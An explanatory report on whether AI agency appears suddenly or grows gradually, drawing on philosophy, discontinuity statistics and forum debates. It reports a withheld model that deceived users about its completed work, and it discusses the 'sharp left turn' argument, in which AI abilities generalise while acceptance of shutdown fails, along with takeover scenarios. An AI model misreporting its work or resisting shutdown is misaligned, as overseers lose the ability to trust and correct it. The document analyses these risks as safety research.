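# Whether AI agency appears at a threshold or grows by degrees

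## What does it mean for an AI system to act on its own, and what would a threshold be?

An AI system acts on its own to the extent that it chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and carries them out without a person directing each step. The chatbots that most people first used in 2022 and 2023 did little beyond answering what someone typed. As of late 2026, several companies offer assistants that handle mail, fill in forms and monitor prices while the user does something else. Researchers disagree about how this ability develops. Some expect it to appear at a threshold, so that a small improvement near that point turns a model that behaves like a tool into one that behaves like an agent. Others expect it to grow step by step, alongside other AI abilities. This matters for safety because an ability that arrives all at once leaves developers little time to notice it. But much of the disagreement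 arises because people mean different things by "agency" and "threshold".

### From language model to agent

Most current systems start from a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a language model. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not specialised for any particular task.

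Scaling means increasing the computation or data used in training, or the size of the model. It was the main source of progress for most of the past decade, which is why so many arguments about thresholds put training computation on the horizontal axis. But since early 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from further training of the base model and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

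Part of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards or penalises the results, and the algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. While pre-training adjusts a model to predict text, reinforcement learning can adjust it to produce outputs that have particular effects, which is one reason it comes up so often in discussions of agency.

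A model alone only turns text into text. Developers wrap it in software called a scaffold, which supplies a memory, a loop, and tools such as a web browser. An AI agent is a model running in such a loop. The model picks an action, such as opening a page, and the software performs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then picks again, until the task is finished or the budget runs out. The same model can run in a chat window or as an agent without any change to its weights, so whether an AI is an agent depends partly on the software around it.

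### Five dimensions of agency

In this report, agency means the capacity to pursue goals through one's own choice of actions. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung divides it into five dimensions, and a system can score high on one and zero on another.

The basic property is goal-directedness. A system has it, minimally, when it reaches certain states from many different starting points and restores them after a disturbance. Dung follows Daniel Dennett in holding that we may attribute a goal whenever doing so helps us to predict, understand or control what the system does, and that the attribution needs no deeper basis. Bacteria meet this standard, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state it consistently returns to. A more demanding version requires goal-directed control as opposed to habitual control. Under habitual control, a system has learned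 which actions tend to bring good results in which situations. Under goal-directed control, it represents the outcomes themselves, their value and the actions that lead to them, and selects the action with the highest expected value. Psychologists distinguish the two in animals by making an outcome less desirable. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and the food then becomes unpleasant, a goal-directed rat presses less at once, while a rat acting from habit continues for a while.

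Dung defines autonomy as a system's ability to start acting without being prompted and, at the higher level, to act more on what it has learned than on what a designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to change the world without a human intermediary, and Dung grades it by how much humans are involved. A system has no efficacy if a person reads its output and does all the acting, low efficacy if it acts while a person supervises and corrects it, and high efficacy if it acts successfully on the physical world without help or monitoring.

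Planning is the ability to make coherent decisions over time, and systems that plan over longer horizons score higher. Dung also requires the system to have learned that some intermediate steps are useful, so hard-wired steps do not count. Intentionality is acting for reasons. It requires something like beliefs, plus the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them. None of the five presupposes consciousness, though Dung acknowledges that this assumption is controversial for intentionality.

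Four systems illustrate these dimensions: a thermostat, a chess program, a chatbot without tools, and a personal agent of 2026, such as one of OpenAI's dots. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks earlier, looks up the shop's price-matching policy, and files for a refund after the user says yes. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a dot that the journalist Casey Newton tried turned down a radio invitation that clashed with Newton's schedule, and helped complete an insurance form by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking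 budget documents.

Dung discusses chess programs and chatbots. This report applies the same definitions to the thermostat and the dot, and some entries below are judgement calls.

| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy (Dung's sense) | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Minimal: restores a set temperature | Minimal: switches the heating by itself, learns nothing | High, in one tiny domain | None | None |
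| Chess program | At least minimal: compares the positions its moves lead to | Little: waits for the other player | Low: acts on a virtual board | Yes, if it learned to play; no, if programmers wrote the rules | None |
| Chatbot without tools | Minimal | None: waits for a prompt | None: a person has to act on the text | Short, mostly within one conversation | Open |
| Personal agent, 2026 | Clear: works towards the user's goals over many steps | Starts tasks before anyone asks | Low to middling: acts on accounts, with approvals | Multi-step jobs and standing duties | Open |

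The thermostat scores higher than the chatbot on efficacy because it can heat a room, while the chatbot can only describe how. The chatbot scores higher on planning. Under Dung's rule, one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some, so the rule doesn't rank these two. The chess row shows the effect of the learning condition. An old-fashioned engine scores nothing on planning, even though it can look many moves ahead, whereas AlphaZero does score because it learned chess by playing against itself.

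If the dimensions can vary separately, the question of when agency arrives may have five answers. Dung holds that once a system has minimal goal-directedness, the other four dimensions are conceptually independent of one another. Without it, they don't make the system an agent. For example, a robot that picks its movements at random acts without prompting and changes its surroundings, but it isn't an agent. The four dimensions may still rise together in practice, and Dung expects the more advanced kinds of planning to correlate strongly with general intelligence.

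In *Agency in Humans and AI*, the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton (2025) list seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, deciding, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. Each lies on a potentially continuous scale. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of them. A sponge larva, which swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle, has some, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call the larva and the vacuum cleaner agents, as long as we keep their limits in mind. Their list is quite different from the previous one, but both describe agency as having several dimensions, most of them graded.

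### Competence, autonomy and propensity

Competence is how well a system performs tasks, regardless of who set the goal. Autonomy is how long and how widely a system acts without a person directing or correcting it. The rest of this report uses this everyday meaning, which is broader than Dung's because it depends on the system's permissions and its supervisor's patience as well as on the system itself. Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has the choice, as distinct from what it can do.

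People often confuse intelligence with agency, including when they design tests. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) rightly complains that benchmarks for AI agents typically score reasoning, choice of tools and task completion rates, and so mix up the two. If a model gets better at writing code, its score on a coding-agent benchmark goes up, even if it is no more persistent or inclined to set itself sub-goals than before. A much-quoted measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It needs the same care in interpretation because it measures competence at long tasks that somebody else chose.

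Propensity is the hardest of the three to infer from a score. OpenAI provided an example the week it launched dots, when it withheld a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that the company scrapped the model, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, while the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* describes a delay over safety concerns. Dots launched on the older GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI calls much better aligned. A model that misreports its work may be as skilled as one that reports honestly. A developer who looked only at completed tasks could miss the difference, and might even prefer the dishonest model, because tasks it falsely reported as done could be counted as completed.

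"AI will suddenly start acting on its own" could mean that AI systems will suddenly become more skilled, that people will suddenly stop supervising them, or that they will begin doing things nobody asked for. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

### What "threshold" can mean

The word has at least five senses in this debate.

The simplest kind of threshold is a jump in a measured score. Models of increasing size keep failing a test until one is large enough to pass. Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it.

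Another kind of threshold is the appearance of a new mechanism inside the system. For instance, a network might pass from habitual to goal-directed control by forming internal machinery that represents outcomes and compares them. Its test score need not jump when this happens, because good habits and good planning score equally well on familiar problems and differ only on unfamiliar ones. A score can also jump without a new mechanism, when a steadily improving skill finally reaches the pass mark.

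Consequences can also jump when everything that leads to them changes smoothly. Suppose an office uses an AI agent for routine paperwork. Checking a piece of its work costs $2 and catches any error, while an error that slips through costs $100. Checking therefore saves money as long as more than 2% of the pieces contain an error. If the error rate gradually falls from 2.5% to 1.5%, a sensible manager will go from checking everything to checking nothing, and the agent's autonomy will jump even though the agent itself has hardly changed.

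A change in the speed of progress is a different kind of threshold. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area) defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes a measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past progress. Its size is measured in years of progress at the old rate. If a measure has been rising by r points a year, and one advance lifts it J points above the trend, the discontinuity has a size of J/r years. Computer chess had a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007. Discontinuities of more than about ten years seem to be rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts had verified around five on measures that people naturally care about, and knew of several other probable cases.

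Acceleration differs from a discontinuity because progress gets faster without a sudden jump. If a measure used to rise at r points a year and starts rising at s, then after t years it is (s − r)t/r years ahead of the old trend. If the speed doubles, progress is one year ahead after one year and three years ahead after three. AI Impacts says that if AI sped up AI research, each step would come only a little faster than the last, so the change would not strictly be a discontinuity, though from outside it could look much like one.

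When r is zero, any progress at all counts as infinitely many years under the formula J/r. AI Impacts gives the example of a brand of scooter, of which the world had none until the first day of production, and sets such cases aside as common and mostly uninteresting. Claims about agency can easily have the same problem. "The number of AI systems that can run a business unaided" stays at zero until the first such system exists, so its first increase is automatically an infinite discontinuity. "The share of a business's work that AI does unaided" is a broader measure with a history, so a jump in it would be informative.

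In the remaining sense, a threshold is a line people draw when they define a concept. Many countries legally treat people as adults at eighteen, though nothing in particular happens to the body on that birthday. If a company calls its models agents once they can work for an hour without help, the last model that fell short may have managed 55 minutes.

In all of these senses, a threshold describes how one thing changes with another, which might be training computation, steps within a single training run, calendar time, or permissions. The same events can look abrupt along one of these axes and flat along another. Dots ran on an existing model, so its launch added no training computation, but its efficacy rises steeply as a function of permissions when a user connects an email account. The claim that agency will appear suddenly is therefore incomplete without a specific dimension of agency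 and a specific axis.

### One formula for both cases

A standard curve makes it easier to see what the two camps are disagreeing about. Let P(x) be the probability that a system succeeds at some task that calls for agency, and let x be whatever is increasing. The logistic curve is

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − x0)))

Here x0 is the midpoint, where the system succeeds half the time, and k sets the steepness. The curve is smooth and S-shaped for any value of k. It rises from 10% to 90% over a distance of 2 ln(9)/k, or about 4.4/k.

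If x counts factors of ten in training computation, each increase of 1 in x means ten times as much computation. We can then compare k = 1 with k = 10.

| Training computation relative to the midpoint | P with k = 1 | P with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times less | 12% | about 0% |
| 10 times less | 27% | 0.005% |
| At the midpoint | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times more | 73% | 99.995% |
| 100 times more | 88% | about 100% |

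The climb from 10% to 90% takes roughly a 25,000-fold increase in computation when k = 1, but less than a threefold increase when k = 10. The first is clearly gradual and the second is clearly a threshold, yet both come from the same formula with different values of k. In these terms, much of the dispute is about the size of k, and people can expect a threshold without believing in anything mysterious.

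Suppose, for illustration, that developers multiply training computation by ten every two years. The gradual curve then takes almost nine years to go from 10% to 90%, and the steep one takes about ten and a half months. Faster growth shortens both periods without changing k, so two people can agree on the curve and still disagree about whether society will have time to adjust.

How sudden the change looks also depends on how often it is measured. Suppose a developer trains a new model at each tenfold increase in computation, and two successive models fall evenly on either side of the midpoint. Their success rates are 38% and 62% if k = 1, but 0.7% and 99.3% if k = 10, which would look like a leap between generations. The steep curve also gives little early warning. At a tenth of the midpoint's computation, the system succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts, so a tester who runs a hundred trials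 will almost certainly see no successes. On the gradual curve, the same tester would see about 27.

The logistic curve is only a convenient model. Real progress can stall halfway or arrive in two waves, and a jump with no values in between would need an infinite k. Each of Dung's dimensions could also have its own k and midpoint.

### Does the word "agent" pick out anything real?

In a 2026 post called *Agency is not a natural kind*, S. J. Beard questions the assumption, made throughout this section so far, that there is such a thing as agency to measure. By "natural kind", Beard means a category that reflects how the world is and does not merely serve our interests. Such a category has either a clear boundary or one clear property that its members have to some extent, and Beard thinks agency has neither. The argument is modeled on Derek Parfit's view that there is no deep fact about whether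 someone is the same person as before, only a collection of other facts that the phrase "same person" sums up. Similarly, when we ask about a system's agency, we want to know a number of other things about how it makes decisions and acts on them. "Agent" is a useful summary when people deal with people, but it may mislead when applied to AI systems.

Beard worries about treating the development of agency as progress towards a fixed endpoint. If a real agent is by definition a flawless maximiser, which ranks all outcomes on a single scale and always acts for the highest, then every actual agent, including humans, looks like an unfinished version of one. The usual support for this view is the money pump. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, only poorer, so agents supposedly face pressure to order their preferences consistently.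 Beard replies that this argument assumes without justification that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or rates them equal. Someone might have no ranking between a good career in writing and a good career in law, and could avoid the pump by refusing any swap for something that is not strictly better. This policy can be described as maximising something, but so can almost any behaviour. Beard's reply seems right, but it shows only that agents need not be flawless maximisers. It leaves open whether training pushes systems towards becoming such maximisers anyway.

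One commenter, Edward, asked which notion of natural kind Beard's argument used. On W. V. Quine's view, a kind is natural if it is useful to science, and agency meets that test as well as many concepts in biology do, so the argument may rule out too much. Edward also objected that utility maximisation belongs to the theory of rationality and is not central to agency. Beard conceded much of this, saying that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind itself and that natural kinds may not have been the most helpful way to put the point, but maintained that many people in AI safety tacitly assume that agents will try to become rational. Another commenter, Roger, argued that evolution and reinforcement learning make agency a fairly natural concept for anything that moves, senses and manipulates. Beard agreed that both processes are likely to produce some goal-directedness, but expected it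 to stay imperfect even over very long runs.

Jason objected that companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that pursue goals, such as an AI that runs a firm, and that those reasons don't depend on anyone's theory of agency. Of the objections raised, this one has the most practical force. Beard replied that incentives are only one part of the issue. That may be true, but Jason's objection moves the argument from the concept of agency to the facts, where it can make progress.

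If Beard is right, part of the threshold dispute is about words. The question of when a system becomes an agent would have no answer beyond a decision about where to draw the line, and two researchers could agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is an agent. The same goes for the claim that today's systems have only pseudo-agency and that real agency is yet to come, unless whoever makes it names a missing mechanism or behaviour. The rest of the dispute concerns questions that have answers whatever one calls the result: whether a score jumps, whether goal-directed control forms inside a network, whether supervisors stop checking, and whether progress speeds up. Beard's view does not favour the gradual side either, because things that are not a natural kind can still appear quickly, as weeds do in a garden.

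Chai and Railton's position would still give some support to a conceptual line. They call their seven capacities a "functional kind" because the capacities together let a system pursue a goal over time and through changing circumstances. If each capacity were of little use without the others, systems should cluster, some with nearly the whole set and some with very little, and a line drawn through the gap would mark a real difference between them. Chai and Railton say only that clusters might correspond to different types of agent. Their own examples count against a wide gap at the bottom of the scale, since the larva and the vacuum cleaner manage well with a partial set. Measurement could settle whether there is a gap higher up, between assistants that work for a user and systems that could keep a long project going unsupervised.

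## Why do some researchers expect a threshold?

Most arguments for a threshold are about general intelligence, the ability to handle problems unlike any a system has encountered before. These arguments extend to agency because the people who make them think general intelligence and goal-directedness arrive together.

### General intelligence as all or nothing

In 2023 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, argued that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. The main analogy is with Turing-completeness. A system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any calculation that any computer can. A machine that only works through a fixed list of sums becomes Turing-complete if it gains unlimited memory and the ability to repeat a step until some condition is met. These small additions take it from a narrow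 range of calculations to every calculation a computer can do. Further improvements may make it faster, but they can't add new kinds of calculation.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some abilities are all or nothing, as Turing-completeness shows.
2. General intelligence is one of them. It is the ability to form new abstractions and build further ones on top, as when people stop tracking thousands of individual traders and think about "the market".
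3. A system with this ability can improve through its own thinking. A system without it depends on outside training to refine its habits.
4. Every step of general reasoning aims at some outcome, so a generally intelligent system is goal-directed, whatever its goal happens to be.

If all this is right, an AI will start to work in a new way at some point in training. Soon afterwards it will become much more capable, and it will pursue goals in situations that nobody trained it for.

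The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Ruthenis supports it by pointing out that people seem able to understand anything, given pen and paper. We can work out why any animal does what it does. If there were only specialised kinds of intelligence, we might see octopuses regularly succeed by methods that made no sense to us. But we would also understand octopuses if humans were simply further along the same scale. One commenter objected that we can usefully rank many animals, and versions of language models, by how smart they are, which is odd if the underlying property has only two values.

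Another commenter pointed out that even very simple systems can be Turing-complete. One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. If the threshold for general intelligence is similarly low, neural networks may have crossed it in the 1990s, and all the progress since then would have been gradual. Ruthenis replied that general intelligence also needs a critical mass of concepts and habits to work on, or else the hand-written AI programs of the last century would have succeeded. That's a sensible answer, but it means that something has to build up by degrees before the threshold.

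AI Impacts considers a related argument, that intelligence might rest on a single simple algorithm that somebody will discover in one step. It replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities have been rare. Anyone who expects one here needs a reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions.

### Shah's reply

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned Ruthenis at length in the comments. He first asked why the first AI with general intelligence should be able to take over the world when humans, who also have it, generally can't. The jump might end at or below human level, he suggested, in which case developers could study the new system and correct their mistakes.

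Ruthenis answered that brain size and an inability to rewrite our instincts limit humans, but that AI training has no reason to stop at the same point. Shah replied that a weak general AI would face similar limits, since the models of the time couldn't get more computing power or change their own weights unless people arranged it. Ruthenis expected training to remove these limits by giving the general component more and more control over the rest of the network. Ruthenis thought developers would let this continue because they wouldn't recognize a weak general AI, which would still run mostly on its old habits and look much like the model before it.

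AI agency might not pass through a weak stage. Ruthenis worried about an "agency overhang": developers already train models with far more computation than a minimal general intelligence would need, so once they find the missing ingredient, the first system to have it could become very strong within a few steps of a single training run.

By the end, Shah found this position consistent but still rejected its core. Shah accepts that universality, the ability in principle to model anything, is binary. But Shah expects the quantities it depends on, such as how complex and general a network's learned rules of thumb are, to rise continuously, with universality arriving when they pass a certain level. Similarly, a child who learns the sounds of the letters one at a time can sound out any regularly spelled word after learning the last one, but reads hardly any better than the day before. Shah expects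 goal-directedness and the ability to adapt to rise continuously too. On this view, ability does not leap when a system becomes universal, and the safety problems look much the same before and after, so developers can learn from earlier systems. Shah thought it plausible that the language models of 2023 were already universal.

They also disagreed about what happens after a system crosses the threshold. Ruthenis expected a new feedback loop, in which the system builds abstractions and uses them to build more, without waiting for training. Shah agreed that such a loop could start, but saw no reason why it should be much more powerful than the many feedback loops AI progress already has, such as better AI helping researchers build better AI. AI Impacts similarly observes that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else.

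Ruthenis argued that existing data may already be enough to determine many scientific laws that nobody has worked out yet, so a system that thinks quickly could outpace ordinary science without waiting for experiments. The example was protein folding, where AI found better methods than people had. It's not a very good example, because those programs were narrow. They show that the data contained answers people hadn't found, but also that AI can extract such answers without general intelligence.

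### A jump in level or a change of speed?

Another commenter proposed a model that has a threshold without any all-or-nothing ingredient. Suppose that each idea a system has leads, on average, to r further ideas. As long as r is below 1, one starting idea produces a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

ideas. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. When r reaches 1, the chain never dies out. So r can creep upwards while the system passes from needing outside help to sustaining itself, rather as a nuclear reaction does at critical mass.

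This model partly supports both views. There is a real threshold at r = 1, but the totals rise steeply before it, so an observer would get some warning. The crossing itself is not dramatic either. If r is 1.01, each round of ideas is 1% larger than the last, so the size of a round doubles after about 70 rounds. That is almost six years if a round takes a month, but three days if a round takes an hour. How sudden the change feels depends on how fast the loop runs and how far r goes beyond 1.

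Shah and Ruthenis came close to agreement on this point. Shah noted that they were by then discussing a sudden change in the rate of progress, not in its level, and that a large enough change in the rate would have much the same implications. By the previous section's formula, progress that becomes ten times as fast is nine years ahead of the old trend after one year, and people living through that year might not care whether it counted as a discontinuity. The size of the speed-up is still in dispute, as is whether it would need a new kind of system.

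People who doubt the threshold can still expect very rapid change. Ruthenis listed Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, among those who don't share the all-or-nothing view. Yet in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, on the current path, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a clear acceleration in the discovery of mathematical results and software vulnerabilities, but none in the optimisation of algorithms. If general intelligence appeared at a single threshold, all three would be more likely to speed up, though perhaps not at the same time.

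### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities start to carry over to areas far from its training but its good behaviour does not. He is more concerned with what happens to a model's good behaviour when general intelligence appears than with how that intelligence works.

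The argument is that training tends to make systems converge on the same general abilities but not on the same goals. Accurate thinking has a simple logical structure, and many kinds of training teach it because mistaken beliefs and bad plans lead to failure in any setting. But a system can think accurately in pursuit of almost any goal, and nothing in the world corrects a goal for being different from the one its developers intended. Almost any goal also gives a capable system a reason to avoid being shut down, so greater ability works against some of the restraints that developers have added.

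Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company called OpenMind. It trains AI systems in many games and simulations, teaches them to let certain characters remove them from play, and finds that they answer moral questions well. The staff conclude that it is easy to align an AI, meaning to get it to pursue the goals its developers intend. Then one system begins to generalise widely. Its training to avoid wishful thinking still works in the new situations, because that is part of thinking well, but its training to accept shutdown fails.

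None of this requires the AI to rewrite itself. Soares observes that humans far surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

The argument implies a sudden danger only if goals fail to carry over and abilities spread to new areas suddenly. If abilities instead spread one area at a time, goals would fail one area at a time too, and developers would see small failures before large ones. Soares supports the claim that abilities spread suddenly mainly with the example of human evolution.

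A commenter further objected that even if solving scientific problems and pursuing goals coherently have the same underlying structure, AI might become superhuman at science long before it pursues goals coherently. The commenter compared this to matter and energy. Physics shows that they are fundamentally the same thing, but our mastery of energy has not let us make matter in bulk, because even a tiny amount of matter takes an enormous amount of energy.

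The evidence so far fits more than one reading. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. Soares had predicted that models would do better before the turn, creating a false sense of security, so good results count for little against the theory. He admits that this is inconvenient, since people who are sceptical now are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late.

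### The argument from human evolution

Natural selection works by small steps, and human brains differ only modestly from those of our closest relatives, yet only humans build aircraft. Soares points out that on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, the performance of life on Earth rises sharply once our species arrives. If one gradual process produced such a rise, AI training, which is also gradual, might produce another. Evolution is also an example of a process producing goals that differ from what it selected for, since it selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people invented condoms once they understood this.

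AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not for the ability to build technology such as aircraft. It is unclear whether early humans were far ahead of other apes in achieving that kind of success. If someone had bred apes for technological skill from the start, there might have been a long series of apes with gradually improving engineering skills, some with brains the size of a chimpanzee's. AI developers aim directly at the skills they want, so they should expect gradual improvement too. It is also unclear how much of the human advantage comes from individual ability. Much of it may come from language, which lets a group keep and share what its members discover.

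A similar reply applies to the argument from brain size. If extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers will buy a great deal of it early, so they won't have a large, cheap improvement left to make when AI gets close to human level.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. It criticises the argument that evolution built the human brain, which gained abilities by learning far faster than evolution could add them, and that AI training will produce a learner that does the same. One difference is that most of what an ancestral human learned in a lifetime died with that person until culture could pass it on. Language models start out with a large part of human culture in their training data, so they can't repeat that leap. Defenders of the analogy answer that science depends not only on passing on ideas but also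 on judging which are sound and building on them, and that an AI that learned to do this without human help could still gain abilities quickly.

The example of condoms is also open to dispute, because a population of eight billion humans is a remarkable reproductive success. Evolution shows that gradual selection can lead to a marked change in the rate of progress, but it is a single case with several plausible causes, so it provides little evidence of how likely another such change is.

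### What past technologies suggest

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends across about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. For each new data point, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years early the new value had arrived. In their example, a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year was at 600 five years ago and is now at 800. The trend predicted 610, so the extra 190 units are worth 95 years of progress. They called a discontinuity large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke with the past trend.

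They found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more. Of these, 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. Ten events produced those 14, since one event can break several records:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
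- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a high-temperature superconductor

About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to jump, so this share is closer to an upper limit than an average. Such discontinuities occurred at a rate of about 0.1% a year per trend, or roughly 1% a decade. Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a discontinuity of even ten years' worth of progress.

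These figures make a very large jump in any particular measure unlikely. But AI advances so fast that a jump equal to three years of progress could catch developers unprepared, and the survey wouldn't have counted it.

Some of the jumps also had a cause that could easily apply to AI agents. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes got steadily faster from 1903, but this didn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they managed it in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so years of steady improvement showed up in the record all at once. Someone who had followed the range and speed of aircraft could have seen the jump coming. An agent might likewise get steadily better at every part of a job but remain useless for the whole job until it can keep going to the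 end.

Grace also found that discontinuities often coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Of the fifteen trends whose rate changed sharply, fourteen had at least one such change at the same time as a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, then began rising by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden advance in agency would be a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a pause in which to adjust.

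Another argument for a threshold is that even if a technology improves smoothly, its value may jump when it becomes good enough for some purpose. AI Impacts responds with the example of an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Makers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, and value for money would hardly jump. The speed of the bullets might still jump, however, so this response offers little reassurance about safety, which depends more on what an AI agent can do than on whether it was worth the price.

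Another reason to expect a threshold is that AI can pass through the range of human ability quickly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) notes that in Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. AI Impacts doubts that people are close enough in ability for matching them to count as a threshold, especially since AI overtakes them at different times on different tasks. The range among professionals is narrow in Go, but agency draws on many skills, so AI is less likely to overtake people in all of them at once.

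### What each argument predicts

*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a later essay, also treats general intelligence as something a model has or lacks. It describes language models as "sleepwalking" because they failed at simple trick questions while succeeding at much harder work. If they ever "wake up", these failures should all disappear abruptly. The essay gives only a 10% chance that this will happen, and an 80% chance that language models will neither become generally intelligent nor automate their own development. So even someone who believes in a threshold may doubt that today's kind of AI will cross it. The essay also holds that AI could automate formal mathematics without general intelligence, so success in mathematics wouldn't show that a model had crossed the threshold.

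The table lists what one would expect to observe under each view. Some entries are explicit predictions, and others follow from the arguments.

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence is all or nothing | Related failures vanish together, and a new general mechanism appears inside the network | Abilities keep arriving one by one, up to and beyond human level |
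| Sharp left turn | Tests of good behaviour improve, then several restraints fail together as abilities spread | Abilities spread very widely and the restraints hold |
| Human evolution as a guide | A modest increase in scale brings outsized gains in many areas at once | Gains stay in line with earlier trends all the way up |
| Shah's continuous view | Weak and partial goal-directedness comes first, and safety methods wear out gradually | Frequent tests find no partial form before the full one |

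Ruthenis doubted that any test of behaviour could reveal the threshold in time. Shah had suggested removing a whole field, such as computational complexity theory, from a model's training data and checking whether the model could reinvent it. Ruthenis considered a similar test, in which developers train a model on everything known up to some date and ask it for later discoveries. If the gap between the training cutoff and the discoveries is short, the model may succeed by combining known ideas that no single person had brought together. If the gap runs from 1940 to 2020, most people would fail too, despite being generally intelligent, and an AI that passed would already be dangerous. A gap of some length in between might work, but Ruthenis doubted that anyone could identify it, and put more hope in tools that inspect a network's internal workings.

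This objection is strong against a single pass-or-fail test but weaker against a series of tests with increasingly long gaps, because nobody would have to choose the right test in advance. If each new generation of models managed slightly longer gaps, that would favour Shah's view, while a sudden jump to far longer gaps would favour Ruthenis's. On Ruthenis's view, however, there might be little time left by then to act on the result.

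## Why do others expect agency to grow with competence?

Nate Soares, who also predicted the sharp left turn, makes one of the clearest arguments for a gradual rise. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares wrote that the language models of the time were bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and didn't seem to want anything. Soares thinks these are more or less the same fact.

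### Long tasks and "wanting"

For Soares, a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. An outside observer can check this, and it implies nothing about feelings. It is close to the minimal goal-directedness that Dung attributes to bacteria. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people would start talking about its goals, whatever was going on inside it.

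Long tasks call for a system that keeps pursuing its goal as circumstances change, because the world is too large and surprising to plan for in advance. Suppose a biology project needs 20 successive experiments, each with three possible results. A complete plan would have to cover about 3.5 billion sequences of results, so to succeed, a system has to react to each result as it comes and then head for the goal again. A system that switched to a new goal at every obstacle would rarely finish. The more a system's success depends on making and revising long plans, the more consistently it will steer towards particular outcomes.

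Soares thinks a chess program that wins however its opponent plays is already steering the board towards checkmate, and that it differs only in degree from a system that wants things in general. This is compatible with his expectation of a sharp change, because agency will jump if competence at long tasks does. If competence rises steadily, agency will too, as Shah expects. The argument doesn't settle whether the rise will be sudden or steady.

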